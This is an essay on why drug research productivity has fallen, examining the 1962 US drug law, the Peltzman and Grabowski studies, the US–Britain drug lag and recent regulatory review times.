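Companies have weak incentives to replace the tests they lose. A better way of testing molecules is harder to own than a molecule, which a company can patent, and rivals benefit from it too. Managers also find it easier to report how many compounds a laboratory screened than how predictive the screening was.

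Regulation may also have contributed to the decline in predictive validity. In the decades after the Second World War, researchers often tried compounds on patients early. They tested few compounds, and many of their experiments were poor by modern standards, but a patient's response predicts other patients' responses much better than a mouse's does. The need for FDA permission, which dates from the 1960s, may have pushed companies towards laboratory tests. But early testing exposed patients to drugs that researchers knew little about, and stricter medical ethics would have ended much of it anyway.

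### Are ideas getting harder to find everywhere?

If research has become less productive in fields that need no licence, licensing looks less necessary as an explanation for drugs. Four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, collected evidence from several such fields. They define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of output / effective number of researchers.

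They calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of male graduates, which removes the effect of rising salaries.

For computer chips, Moore's law amounted to growth of about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. Over the same years the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. The same rate of progress therefore took 18 times as many people, and research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. The working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), has these results for chips, crops and medicine:

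| Field | Growth in research effort | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 5- to 23-fold | −6.2% to −9.9% |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 7- to 23-fold | −4.4% to −7.3% |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 2- to 6-fold | −3.3% to −6.1% |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | 2- to 11-fold | +1.3% to −3.4% |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | About 9-fold | −3.5% |
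| Years of life saved from heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5- to 24-fold | −3.7% to −7.2% |

The ranges for crops depend on whether research effort includes work on crop protection, such as pesticides, or only work on seeds. For heart disease, Bloom and colleagues had no good figures on spending, so they counted scientific publications, either all of them or only those reporting clinical trials. They did the same for cancer and found that productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Each publication of a cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. Across the American economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years since the 1930s.

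One possible reason is that scientists have more to learn before they can discover anything new. Bloom and colleagues cite Benjamin Jones's finding that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages and working in larger teams.

### What chips and crops imply about regulation

Chips don't need government approval before they are sold, yet research productivity in chips fell about as fast as in drugs. The table shows a smaller decline for drugs because it includes the recovery after 2007. From 1970 to 2007, drug research became 11 times less productive, a fall of about 6.5% a year. A decline as steep as Eroom's law can therefore happen without premarket approval, so the decline in drugs alone doesn't show that regulation caused it.

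The comparison is inexact because Bloom and colleagues measured chip output by percentage growth and drug output by the number of approvals. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier draft, questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. If we instead count the transistors that each researcher adds to a chip, chip research has become far more productive since 1971. Crops are also an imperfect comparison, because the United States requires approval for pesticides and genetically modified seeds, though not for conventionally bred seeds.

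We also can't use the other fields to estimate how fast drug research would have declined without regulation, because their rates vary so widely. If the rate without regulation was 5% a year and the actual rate was 7%, the two-point difference would have left drug research about 70% less productive over the sixty years from 1950 than it would otherwise have been. If the rate without regulation was 7%, regulation contributed nothing to the trend. Both figures are well within the range for unlicensed research.

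Bloom and colleagues' explanation for the steep fall in chip research productivity may also apply to drugs. In their model, each discovery makes the next one harder, so a field that expands its research quickly also uses up its easy discoveries quickly. They estimate that each 1% improvement in chips lowered research productivity by only about 0.2%, while each 1% rise in productivity in the whole economy lowered it by more than 3%. Research productivity in chips still fell fast because growing demand for better chips led the industry to add researchers quickly. Drug companies' research spending also grew quickly, so we would expect some decline in their research productivity whatever the FDA did.

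Evidence from abroad also suggests a general cause. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) repeated the company-level part of the analysis for China and Germany and found that research productivity had fallen there too. This counts against purely American explanations of the general slowdown, but the companies they studied came from across the economy, so the finding is weak evidence about the effect of drug regulators.

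### Is the bottleneck after the idea?

Several economists doubt that ideas have become harder to find. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, point out that the finding depends on a model in which growth is proportional to the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so anything that stops a good idea from raising output looks like a shortage of ideas.

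In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked confidential census records of American companies to patents from 1977 to 2021. They examined separately whether research still led to patents and whether patents still went with growth. In the late 1970s, a company that raised its research spending by 10% tended to get about 2.6% more patents. By the mid-2010s, it tended to get about 4.8% more. Patents per research dollar also rose, as did breakthrough patents, meaning those that differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Among publicly listed companies, ordinary patents per research dollar fell, so the disagreement with earlier studies may come partly from their reliance on those companies.

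The link between patents and sales per worker did not weaken either. But the part of growth not explained by each company's own patents fell, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that companies may be learning less from one another's ideas, and they list regulation among other things that can affect growth.

Tadepalli (2025), in Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, argues that the bottleneck is in the market. Even if plant breeders produce better seeds every year, for example, yields will stagnate if farmers don't buy them. He cites research showing that the most productive American companies no longer gain market share from weaker rivals as they once did, and that lagging companies find it harder to catch up. The causes could include the market power of established companies, regulation that keeps out new ones, or investors who are bad at finding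 promising firms. He says nobody yet has a clear answer.

There are good replies to this. Patents differ in how much progress they represent, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, while information and business services took over, so the rise in patents may reflect software more than medicine. Tadepalli's explanation also fits chips poorly, since they had eager buyers throughout and still needed 18 times as many researchers.

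The two sides may disagree less than their titles suggest. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Companies could produce more patents per dollar while each patent added a smaller percentage to what was already there. Fort and colleagues also note that although research leads to more patents in their results, the total stock of patents need not grow any faster.

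The distinction between having an idea and getting it to market matters for drugs because a company usually patents a molecule before it starts large trials. Patent counts therefore miss the most expensive part of drug development. If ideas for drugs are as plentiful as ever but few become medicines, the cause could be a demanding regulator, but it could equally be laboratory tests that select the wrong molecules, or existing drugs so good that new ones are not worth finishing.

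### What each explanation predicts

Several of these causes probably operate together, but their predictions differ. If regulation has a large effect, then output, cost or speed should change within a few years of a change in the rules, and most for the products that the rules affect. Comparing diseases helps to separate the other explanations, because cheap old drugs should discourage research where treatment is already good, while bad tests should hold it back where treatment is still poor.

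Comparisons between countries are less decisive, because American rules also affect the supply of drugs elsewhere.

| Explanation | Timing | Differences between countries | Differences between diseases | Response to a rule change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap old drugs | Gradual, worse as patents expire | Small where the same generics are on sale | Worst where generics work well | Small, unless the rule changes what a new drug must beat |
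| Cautious regulator | Drops after new laws and scandals | Later or fewer drugs under stricter rules | Worst where approval needs long or large trials | Clear, and largest for the products affected |
| Adding money and staff | Follows profits and budgets | Small among global companies | Worst where many companies chase one idea | Small; budget cuts should cost few drugs |
| Mass screening with poor tests | Gradual, worse from the 1980s | Small | Worst where tests predict badly, as in stroke | Small, unless companies can test in patients sooner |
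| Low-hanging fruit | Gradual, faster when research expands | Small | Worst in long-studied diseases | Small |
| Weak markets for new ideas | Mostly after 2000 | Vary with competition and ease of entry | No clear pattern | Clear if the rule had kept new companies out |

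## Before and after the 1962 drug law, with Britain as a comparison

The American drug law of 1962 is useful for studying the effect of regulation because it changed the rules for every new drug at once. About ten years later, economists began estimating how many drugs it had prevented, and opponents of the FDA still cite their estimates.

### What the law changed

Senator Estes Kefauver wanted a law to reduce drug prices. His bill had too little support in the Senate until the thalidomide disaster, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases. Congress then removed most of the price measures, put the emphasis on safety and effectiveness, and passed the bill in October 1962.

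Thalidomide was not on sale in the United States at the time because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had held up the application. She thought the testing was inadequate. But companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for research with almost no supervision. Seidman reports that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets. About 20,000 patients took the drug, at least 624 of them pregnant, and doctors did not have to tell patients it was experimental. Ten women who took these tablets early in pregnancy had babies with deformities.

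The older law, from 1938, required evidence that a drug was safe. A company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA had rejected the application. Lifesaving drugs such as insulin can be dangerous, so the agency considered effectiveness when it judged their safety, but it could not demand evidence that a drug worked.

The 1962 amendments required companies to prove effectiveness in controlled studies, ended automatic approval and gave the FDA control over tests on people. Companies also had to limit their advertising to claims the agency had approved. By rough estimates, the average review time rose from 7 months in 1961 to 27 months in 1967.

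A recent essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the law did not address the problem with thalidomide. The drug worked well as a sedative but was unsafe, and the FDA already regulated safety. This is a fair criticism of the requirement to prove effectiveness, but the law also controlled human testing, which was how thalidomide had reached American patients.

### The size of the fall

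*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, a 1978 paper by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, reported a steep fall in the number of new drugs introduced in the United States. Companies introduced 233 from 1957 to 1961, 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. These counts came from Paul de Haen, who published lists of new medicines.

The FDA's own counts, in its *Summary of NDA Approvals & Receipts, 1938 to the present*, fell much less, from 106 to 72 and then 62. The two sources differ modestly after 1962 but by more than a factor of two before it. The reason isn't clear, but de Haen and the FDA probably defined a new drug differently. The FDA's table uses de Haen's figures through 1950, when it lists 32 new drugs, and the agency's own from 1951, when it lists 10.

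The FDA's claim that the decline began before the law is true of total approvals, which fell from 346 in 1956 to 155 in 1961. But nearly all of those approvals were for new versions or combinations of old drugs. Approvals of new drugs rose from 16 in 1957 to 23 in 1961, then fell back to 16 in the agency's year ending June 1962, before Congress passed the law. That drop could be a first reaction to thalidomide or normal variation.

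### Peltzman's forecast

The economist Sam Peltzman published the first major cost-benefit study of the law in 1973. He assumed that companies develop more drugs when they expect a bigger market. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he built a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from three variables. The most important was the size of the prescription drug market two years earlier, since companies then needed only about two years to develop a drug. He then applied the model to data from later years to estimate how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law.

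The model predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, according to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a text by critics of the agency. The actual average was 16. Peltzman attributed the whole 61% shortfall to the law.

The model adds less to the raw figures than it seems to. The average before the law was about 40 a year, so the forecast essentially assumes that companies would have carried on as before. The model matched the earlier years well, but that is not very impressive with three variables and only fifteen years of data. It also omits the state of science, the cost of research and attitudes to risk. If any of these changed after 1962, the model treats the result as an effect of the law.

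Peltzman then estimated the law's monetary value to patients. He thought it saved them about $100 million a year that they would have spent on ineffective drugs. But they lost $300 million to $400 million a year because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and about $50 million because weaker competition raised prices. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases. (*Peltzman Revisited* applies a similar approach to generic drugs and Covid vaccines.) The largest loss depends on the forecast, so if the law caused only half of the shortfall in new drugs, much of the net loss disappears.

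### Did only useless drugs disappear?

Peltzman tested in two ways whether the missing drugs would have worked. He reasoned that doctors would gradually stop prescribing a useless drug, so he compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later. He found little difference, even for drugs launched before the law. He also looked at ratings by hospitals, state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association, which suggested that both before and after 1962, fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective. If a tenth of 40 new drugs a year were useless, blocking them all would have removed only four a year, but the number of new drugs fell by 24 a year.

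The test based on demand is weak because it assumes doctors can tell from experience which drugs work, so the expert ratings are better evidence. Many patients recover without treatment, and Seidman points out that a doctor who runs no large controlled experiments will generally learn little from experience.

Sales figures also suggest that the decline in new drugs was not limited to minor ones. Drugs introduced in the previous five years made up 20% of drug sales in 1961 but only 5.5% in 1971. The average new drug's share of sales fell slightly, from 0.09% to 0.07%. If only minor drugs had disappeared, the average share should have risen.

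FDA officials replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. The agency drew up four lists of important drugs between 1971 and 1974. *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (Grabowski, 1976) compares these lists, which differ widely, with the number of important drugs for 1959 ranging from 4 to 21.

| Count | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 | Fall from first period to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
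| All new drugs, de Haen | 233 | 93 | 76 | 67% |
| All new drugs, FDA | 106 | 72 | 62 | 42% |
| Important drugs, FDA's 1971 list | 76 | 56 | 33 (to 1970) | 46% a year |
| Important drugs, FDA's 1972 list | 32 | 27 | 24 | 25% |
| Important drugs, FDA's 1973 list | 37 | 33 | 26 | 30% |
| Important drugs, FDA's 1974 list | 22 | 24 | 21 | 5% |

Only the 1974 list, which the FDA's commissioner presented to the Senate, supports the claim that nothing had changed. Grabowski found the agency's statistics unconvincing. But on all four lists the number of important drugs fell by less than de Haen's total, so minor drugs probably made up much of the loss.

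### Other reasons for the fall

The economist Stanley Lebergott told senators in 1973 that the fright over thalidomide would have reduced the number of new drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". A manager at the drug company Eli Lilly argued that scientists had developed better and more expensive tests for poisoning and birth defects, which companies would have used anyway to avoid lawsuits.

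Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner, preferred the low-hanging fruit explanation, which people then called research depletion. He said medicine had reached a plateau and needed new basic discoveries before it could produce many more drugs. As evidence, he pointed out that the number of new drugs had also declined in Britain, France and West Germany, where the American law did not apply.

Critics replied that American taxpayers were paying for huge amounts of basic medical research, which should have created new opportunities. The European evidence was also weaker than it looked. European governments had tightened their own rules after thalidomide. American companies also supplied around 40% of the drugs sold in Britain, so when they developed fewer drugs, Britain got fewer too. Much of the fall in new drugs in Britain during the 1960s was a fall in drugs discovered in American laboratories.

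### Baily's attempt to separate the causes

Martin Baily, another economist, had tried in 1972 to measure depletion and regulation separately. He used data from 1954 to 1969 to estimate this equation:

log(*N*/*E*) = 4.71 − 1.34*D* − 0.039*P*

*N* is the number of new drugs that American companies discovered and introduced in a year. *E* is their average inflation-adjusted research spending four to six years earlier, so *N*/*E* measures drugs per research dollar. *D* represents the law, and is 0 up to 1961 and 1 afterwards. *P* represents depletion, on the theory that a burst of discoveries leaves fewer for later. It is the average number of new drugs a year between seven and thirteen years earlier.

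The coefficient on *D* implies that the law multiplied the research cost of a new drug by 3.8. Depletion also raised this cost. If companies had introduced ten more drugs a year in the earlier period, they would now get about a third fewer drugs per dollar.

When Grabowski and colleagues repeated the calculation with five more years of data, the coefficient on depletion fell from 0.039 to 0.003, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is probably because of how Baily measured depletion. By 1974, *P* covered the years 1961 to 1967, when few new drugs appeared, so the equation implied that opportunities were recovering, even though drugs per dollar kept falling.

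The law's apparent effect grew as the apparent effect of depletion shrank. The new coefficient on *D* implies that the law multiplied costs by more than nine, which is hard to believe. It shows a problem with using only American data. Because *D* switches from 0 to 1 in 1962, its coefficient can reflect anything that got worse after 1961.

### Britain as a control

Grabowski and colleagues wanted to compare the United States with a country that had similar conditions but not the 1962 law. Britain was the best candidate because it had a strong drug industry and similar standards of medicine, its scientists read the same journals, and thalidomide had harmed many British children. If the depletion of research opportunities, fear after thalidomide or better safety tests had caused the American decline, they should have caused a similar decline in Britain.

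British rules were looser than American ones. In 1963 a committee began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale, roughly as the United States had done since 1938. Companies did not have to prove effectiveness or get official permission for human trials until 1971.

The study compares research productivity, defined as the number of new drugs discovered and introduced in a country per dollar of research spending there five years earlier. It assigns each drug to the country of the laboratory that discovered it, regardless of who owns the laboratory, so a drug from Pfizer's British laboratory counts as British. This keeps the decline in American discoveries from directly reducing the British figures.

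| Period | New drugs per $100 million, United States | New drugs per $100 million, Britain | American fall since 1960–61 | British fall since 1960–61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 23 | 41 | | |
| 1962–66 | 5.4 | 23 | 4.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1966–70 | 3.9 | 14 | 5.9-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1970–74 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 8.0-fold | 6.7-fold |

(Spending is in 1963 dollars.)

By the late 1960s, productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If causes common to both countries explain the threefold fall, American regulation accounts for the remaining twofold fall.

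Grabowski and colleagues then fitted a model to American data from 1954 to 1974. They assumed that without the law, American productivity would have fallen after 1960 at the British rate, about 15% a year, and estimated how much further the law reduced it. By their estimate, the law increased the research cost of a new drug 2.3-fold. Other versions of the model, including some that used the FDA's average review time to measure strictness, gave increases of 1.8-fold or more. They concluded that regulation was responsible for more than a third of the rise in the cost of a new drug during the decade after the law.

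This estimate is too low for two reasons. First, some of the British decline may be due to regulation, because Britain also tightened its rules in 1963. Grabowski and colleagues' best estimate was that British productivity dropped by about 30% that year. The drop was not statistically significant, but with only eleven years of data, that is weak evidence that regulation had no effect. Second, British companies designed many of their drugs for sale in the United States, so the American law probably raised their costs too. The team knew about both problems and preferred an estimate that was too low to one that was too high.

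The estimate could also be too high because the comparison in the table starts from only two years, 1960 and 1961, the earliest with British data. If those were unusually good years in the United States, the American fall looks too large. The statistical model is less vulnerable to this because its American data go back to 1954.

The choice of list matters more. Between 1957–61 and 1967–71, the number of new drugs fell threefold in de Haen's lists but only 1.7-fold in the FDA's. Reducing the sixfold fall in American productivity in the same proportion would make it a little over threefold, about the same as Britain's. Regulation would then explain very little. This correction may be unfair, because many of the British figures also came from de Haen, and a stricter definition of a new drug might shrink the British fall as well.

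The last row of the table is also hard to interpret. By 1970–74 Britain's decline had nearly matched America's. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that this was because Britain began to require proof of effectiveness in 1971. If so, Britain is a second example of the same effect. But Britain might instead have gone through the same decline a few years later for other reasons, and we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

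### Later evidence

The British comparison combines all classes of drugs. In *Product quality regulation and innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (1979), Steven Wiggins used data from the 1970s on separate classes, such as drugs for heart disease or infections. This is a better test, because depletion and regulation need not affect every class equally. He estimated how regulation changed both the amount of research companies did and the number of drugs they got from it. According to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, he concluded in a 1981 article that stricter regulation had raised costs and reduced the number of new drugs.

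The drug industry's real research spending kept growing for decades, though economists had feared that companies would cut back. David Schwartzman had estimated that the return on drug research fell from 22.8% a year in the early 1960s to 6.6% for drugs introduced between 1966 and 1972. Grabowski and colleagues thought that, if he was right, much of the cutback was still to come.

The number of new drugs also recovered. The FDA counted 105 from 1974 to 1978, one fewer than from 1957 to 1961, so delays probably caused part of the earlier fall. Between 1961 and 1967 the average review became 20 months longer. This alone would have reduced approvals over those six years by more than a quarter, even if companies had submitted the same drugs and the FDA had approved them all. Longer testing before review would have delayed more approvals. Once the delays stopped growing, approvals could return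 to their old level.

This recovery is a problem for applying Peltzman's result to the present. The Cato Institute essay suggests that the law may be reducing the number of good new drugs by about 60%. Approvals returned to their old level in the 1970s, so the law could have had that effect then only if approvals would otherwise have risen to two and a half times that level. Research budgets grew enough to make some increase plausible, but Peltzman's model did not predict one.

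There is better evidence for a lasting increase in the cost of each drug. In the late 1970s, companies were spending several times as much on research as they had before the law, for the same number of new drugs. A reasonable estimate is that regulation doubled the cost, though the two lists disagree and the true effect could be much smaller. Even a doubling would explain only a small part of Eroom's law. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that American research productivity was already falling by about 10% a year between 1954 and 1960, when a company could still sell a new drug after 60 days if the FDA did nothing.

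## The drug lag: when the same medicine reaches different countries

Estimates of how many drugs the 1962 law prevented depend on a guess about how many there would have been without it. Researchers can avoid that guess by comparing when a medicine approved in two countries went on sale in each. If it reached British patients in 1965 and American patients in 1968, the American drug lag was three years. A shortage of scientific ideas can't explain such a gap, because the drug already existed. But this method measures only delay, so it misses any drug that companies never developed.

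### When Britain was first

William Wardell's *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973) started the debate. Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared nine classes of drugs from 1962 to 1971. Wardell and Lasagna's *Regulation and Drug Development* gives the full counts. Both countries got 82 of the drugs. Britain got 43 of these first, by an average of 2.8 years, and the United States got 25 first, by an average of 2.4 years. The other 14 arrived in both countries in the same year. A further 98 drugs were on sale in only one of the two countries by the end of 1971, 77 in Britain and 21 in the United States.

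The average lag for the 82 shared drugs was smaller than these figures suggest. Britain had a total of 120 years of earlier access and the United States had 59, a difference of about nine months per drug.

Most of the American disadvantage therefore lay in the 77 drugs that Americans could not buy at all. A simple count weights these drugs equally, but they varied greatly in value. One was guanoxan, a treatment for high blood pressure that often affected the liver. Its use in Britain was less than 0.25% that of methyldopa, a standard treatment. Another was co-trimoxazole, an antibacterial combination that could save patients when other drugs had failed. According to Wardell's 1979 article *More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, the United States was the 106th country to approve it.

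The lag was widest for diuretics and for drugs that treat the heart and circulation, the gut, the lungs and bacterial infections. There was little difference for cancer drugs. This suggests that much of the delay came from how particular FDA offices applied the law. For example, the agency approved no new heart medicines until it reorganised its staff. Wardell reports a similar gap for high blood pressure, for which the FDA approved no new drugs between 1963 and 1973. The gap in antibacterial drugs had closed by 1974 under the same statute.

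Two other facts point to regulation of some kind. According to *Deadly Overcaution*, an attack on the FDA by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, drugs introduced in both countries from 1962 to 1965 reached the United States six months before Britain on average. From 1966 to 1971, as the new law took full effect, they reached the United States 15 months after Britain. The United States was also late to get drugs that American companies had developed. It was the 15th country to get the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin and the 39th to get the antibiotic cephalexin.

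The lag lasted through the 1980s. *The drug lag* (Kaitin, Mattison and colleagues, 1989) found that, of the drugs introduced in both countries from 1977 to 1987, 114 reached Britain first and 41 reached the United States first. The average lag was 1.9 years in both halves of that period.

Wardell and Lasagna asked 45 specialists in Rochester, New York, about salbutamol, and only six had heard of it. The drug was not available in the United States, but it was by then the leading asthma drug among British experts. Those experts thought that without salbutamol and a similar drug, nearly half of the patients taking them would have worse control of their asthma. The experts had chosen these drugs themselves, so their estimates may be too high.

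### The beta-blockers

The most famous case is that of beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Britain approved the first important one, propranolol, in 1965. The FDA followed in 1968, but only for certain disorders of heart rhythm and two uncommon conditions. According to Wardell and Lasagna, the FDA did not approve propranolol for angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) until 1973, and had still not approved it for high blood pressure by 1975. A comparison of first approvals therefore shows a lag of three years but leaves out the longer delays for angina and high blood pressure.

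American doctors could legally prescribe propranolol for these other purposes. But the manufacturer could not provide instructions for them, and a doctor who prescribed the drug this way had a weaker defence if a patient sued.

The FDA also held up newer beta-blockers because it suspected that they caused tumours in mice. Its commissioner, Donald Kennedy, argued in 1978 that some of them appeared to be potential causes of tumours, and that the delay had spared Americans a dangerous exposure. Wardell replied that one of them, practolol, could save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors gave it to the right heart-attack patients. Practolol also had serious side effects, and about 1,000 people in Britain made claims for injuries. Both men could have been right, because Kennedy was counting the harm to everyone who might take these drugs for years, while Wardell was counting the benefit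 to patients at high risk of dying soon.

In November 1981 the FDA approved another beta-blocker, timolol, to prevent second heart attacks. The agency estimated that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year.

### Counting deaths from delay

The usual way to estimate deaths from a drug lag is to multiply the lives a drug saves each year by the length of the delay. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, does this for timolol. He estimates 4,000 to 5,800 deaths if the delay is counted from the decisive trial, which appeared seven months before approval, and 45,000 to 70,000 if it is counted from 1974, when the first clinical evidence for beta-blockers appeared. The second estimate is about twelve times the first only because the delay starts earlier, and researchers spent part of the seven years between 1974 and approval finding out whether the treatment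 worked. Gieringer concedes in a footnote that doctors could have prescribed propranolol instead.

Slow adoption by doctors might seem to be a further problem, since a new drug saves few lives in its first year. In fact it need not matter. Let *B*(*t*) be the lives a drug saves per year, *t* years after approval, and suppose a better drug replaces it at a fixed date, *T* years after it could first have been approved. A delay of *d* years then costs

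∫₀ᵀ *B*(*t*) d*t* − ∫₀ᵀ⁻ᵈ *B*(*t*) d*t* = ∫ from *T* − *d* to *T* of *B*(*t*) d*t*.

In words, patients lose the last *d* years of the drug's use, when adoption is at its highest, however slowly it began.

This assumes that approval starts adoption. Drugs for high blood pressure went on sale in the 1950s, but in 1960–62 only 12% of Americans with the condition had it controlled by treatment. The share reached 45% or more after a public campaign in the early 1970s. Approving the drugs a year earlier would not have brought the campaign forward.

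Estimates of deaths caused by a delay also depend on how many patients would have taken the drug. The Competitive Enterprise Institute estimates that 8,000 to 15,000 people died during the FDA's nine-and-a-half-month review of misoprostol, which prevents stomach ulcers caused by painkillers. That estimate assumes that every patient at risk would have taken the drug and that the entire review was avoidable. If one in ten had taken it, the figure would be 800 to 1,500.

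Gieringer's best-known estimate covers all drugs together. Using death statistics and the opinions of medical experts, he judged that new drugs had cut annual deaths from eleven diseases by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people between 1950 and 1977, an average improvement of 1.9 to 3.8 each year. In a population of 200 million, delaying this progress by one year would cause 3,700 to 7,600 additional deaths annually, or 37,000 to 76,000 per decade. He then widened the range to 21,000 to 120,000 per decade to account for review times of 8 to 19 months and doubts about whether to include tuberculosis.

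This range is Gieringer's projection of how many deaths later delays would cause if later drugs were as good as earlier ones. Most of the benefit came from drugs approved before 1962, when reviews were short. At least 70% of it also came from high blood pressure and stroke, where approval dates did not control adoption. On the other hand, he understated the harm by leaving out all non-fatal illness and every drug that companies abandoned. The totals per decade are guesswork, but the seven-month timolol figure is much firmer because a trial had measured the drug's benefit. It supports the claim that a short delay to one important drug can cause thousands of deaths.

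### The United States moves ahead

The American lag faded in the 1990s and then reversed. *Comparison Of Approval Dates Of New Substances* (Batscheider, Shlaen and colleagues, 2025) gives recent figures for the United States and the European Union, which approves most new drugs through the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

| Period | Compared with | Shared drugs, United States first | Shared drugs, other side first | Only in United States | Only on other side |
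|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962–71 (nine classes) | Britain | 25 | 43 | 21 | 77 |
| 1977–87 | Britain | 41 | 114 | 54 | 70 |
| 2018–23 | European Union | 57% | 11% | 113 | 40 |

(The percentages for 2018–23 count only leads of more than six months.)

In 2025, 32 of the 46 new drugs approved by the FDA's drug centre were approved in the United States before any other country.

Reviews had become much faster, while the requirement to prove effectiveness stayed in force throughout. The Competitive Enterprise Institute puts the average American review at over 32 months at the end of the 1980s. BioCentury's *Study shows FDA faster at reviews than EMA, Health Canada* reports that Nicholas Downing and colleagues at Yale found a median of 322 days for 2001 to 2010, against 366 at the EMA and 393 in Canada. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, but the drop of nearly 22 months is close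 to the whole lag of the 1980s. Faster review, which the FDA achieved partly with fees from drug companies, could therefore explain most of the change.

Critics objected that the Yale study counted only time on the FDA's own review clock, not the total time a product takes to win approval (Gaffney, 2012, *Researchers*). Downing's team repeated the comparison for 2011 to 2015 and found median review times of 306 days at the FDA and 383 at the EMA (PharmTech, 2017, *Study Compares Regulatory Review at FDA with EMA*). When drugs were grouped by type of disease, the FDA was faster only for cancer and blood disorders, according to NovaMedica (2017). It also reviewed rare-disease drugs faster.

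### Where companies apply first

A regulator cannot approve a drug before a company applies, and companies now usually apply to the FDA first. Papanicolas and colleagues (2026), in *Review times for new drugs and submission delays*, compared the FDA with four other regulators from 2014 to 2022. The FDA received 70% of first applications. Median review times ranged from 9.2 to 14.1 months, but the median delay before a company applied ranged from nothing at the FDA to 18.5 months in Australia. Drugs became available at different times mostly because companies applied at different times.

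Europe is a partial exception, because slow review does delay cancer drugs there. In 2022, companies applied to the EMA only 66 days after their first application elsewhere, according to *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*. For cancer drugs from 2010 to 2019, *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* (Lythgoe and colleagues, 2022) found a median gap of 20 days between the European and US applications, but a median review of 426 days in Europe and 200 in the United States. About two months of the European time was spent waiting for the European Commission to confirm the agency's advice.

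Some drugs never reach Europe. The consultancy CRA, in a report published by a German drug-industry association, found that 37% of the medicines the FDA approved from 2016 to 2025 had no EMA approval, mainly because companies had not applied.

Money helps to explain these choices. Papanicolas and colleagues found that companies applied earlier for expensive drugs. They also applied about six months earlier for drugs of moderate or high medical value than for those of low value, so counting late drugs overstates the harm of the lag. Mulcahy's *Comparing New Prescription Drug Availability and Launch Timing* reports that new drugs account for 12.8% of drug spending in the United States and 6.9% in comparable countries. After the United States, companies launch soonest in Japan and Germany, both large markets. Even after approval, companies in Canada took another 133 days on average to start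 selling, according to *How long do new medicines take to reach Canadian patients*.

The present American lead therefore overstates how much faster the FDA is than other regulators. The same reasoning strengthens Wardell's case, because the United States was also the largest drug market in the 1970s and still got many drugs late.

### Starting the first human trials

Any lag that American rules still cause may come at the start of human testing. Wardell reported in 1979 that American companies had begun human testing of about 10% of their new drugs abroad up to 1969, and that the share might since have reached 45%. The FDA now says that its process has helped push early research to China and Australia, according to RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*.

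In the United States, a company needs an ethics board's approval and the FDA's permission to start a trial. Under Australia's notification scheme, an ethics committee reviews the science of most early trials, and the company then only has to notify the regulator, which can inspect or stop the trial. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, says Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast. That figure comes from informal interviews with industry leaders, not from trial records. Australia also refunds up to 43.5% of what small companies spend on eligible research, so not every company that moves a trial there does so to avoid the FDA.

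China's advantage comes from investigator-led trials, which doctors can run with the approval of their hospital and its ethics committee, without applying to the national drug regulator. Companies use these trials to get early results in people. For other trials, since 2018 a company in China has been able to start if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days. In 2025 the regulator cut this to 30 working days for some innovative drugs, but that is still about six weeks, longer than the FDA's 30 calendar days.

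China still tends to approve drugs later than the United States does. RAPS reports on a study of cancer drugs from 2020 to 2025, when China approved 94 and the FDA approved 87. For drugs that both approved, the FDA's approval came a median of 164 days earlier.

In its budget request for 2027, the FDA proposes a notification route for some early trials, and the pilot program it launched in September 2026 has a similar aim. Removing the 30-day wait would by itself save only a month. Companies would save more time if they could prepare less before they start, but this could also expose volunteers to more risk. Teslo argues that faster small trials would help researchers learn how drugs behave in people. If so, the main benefit would be choosing better which drugs to develop, since laboratory and animal tests often predict results in patients poorly.

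### Delays that every country shares

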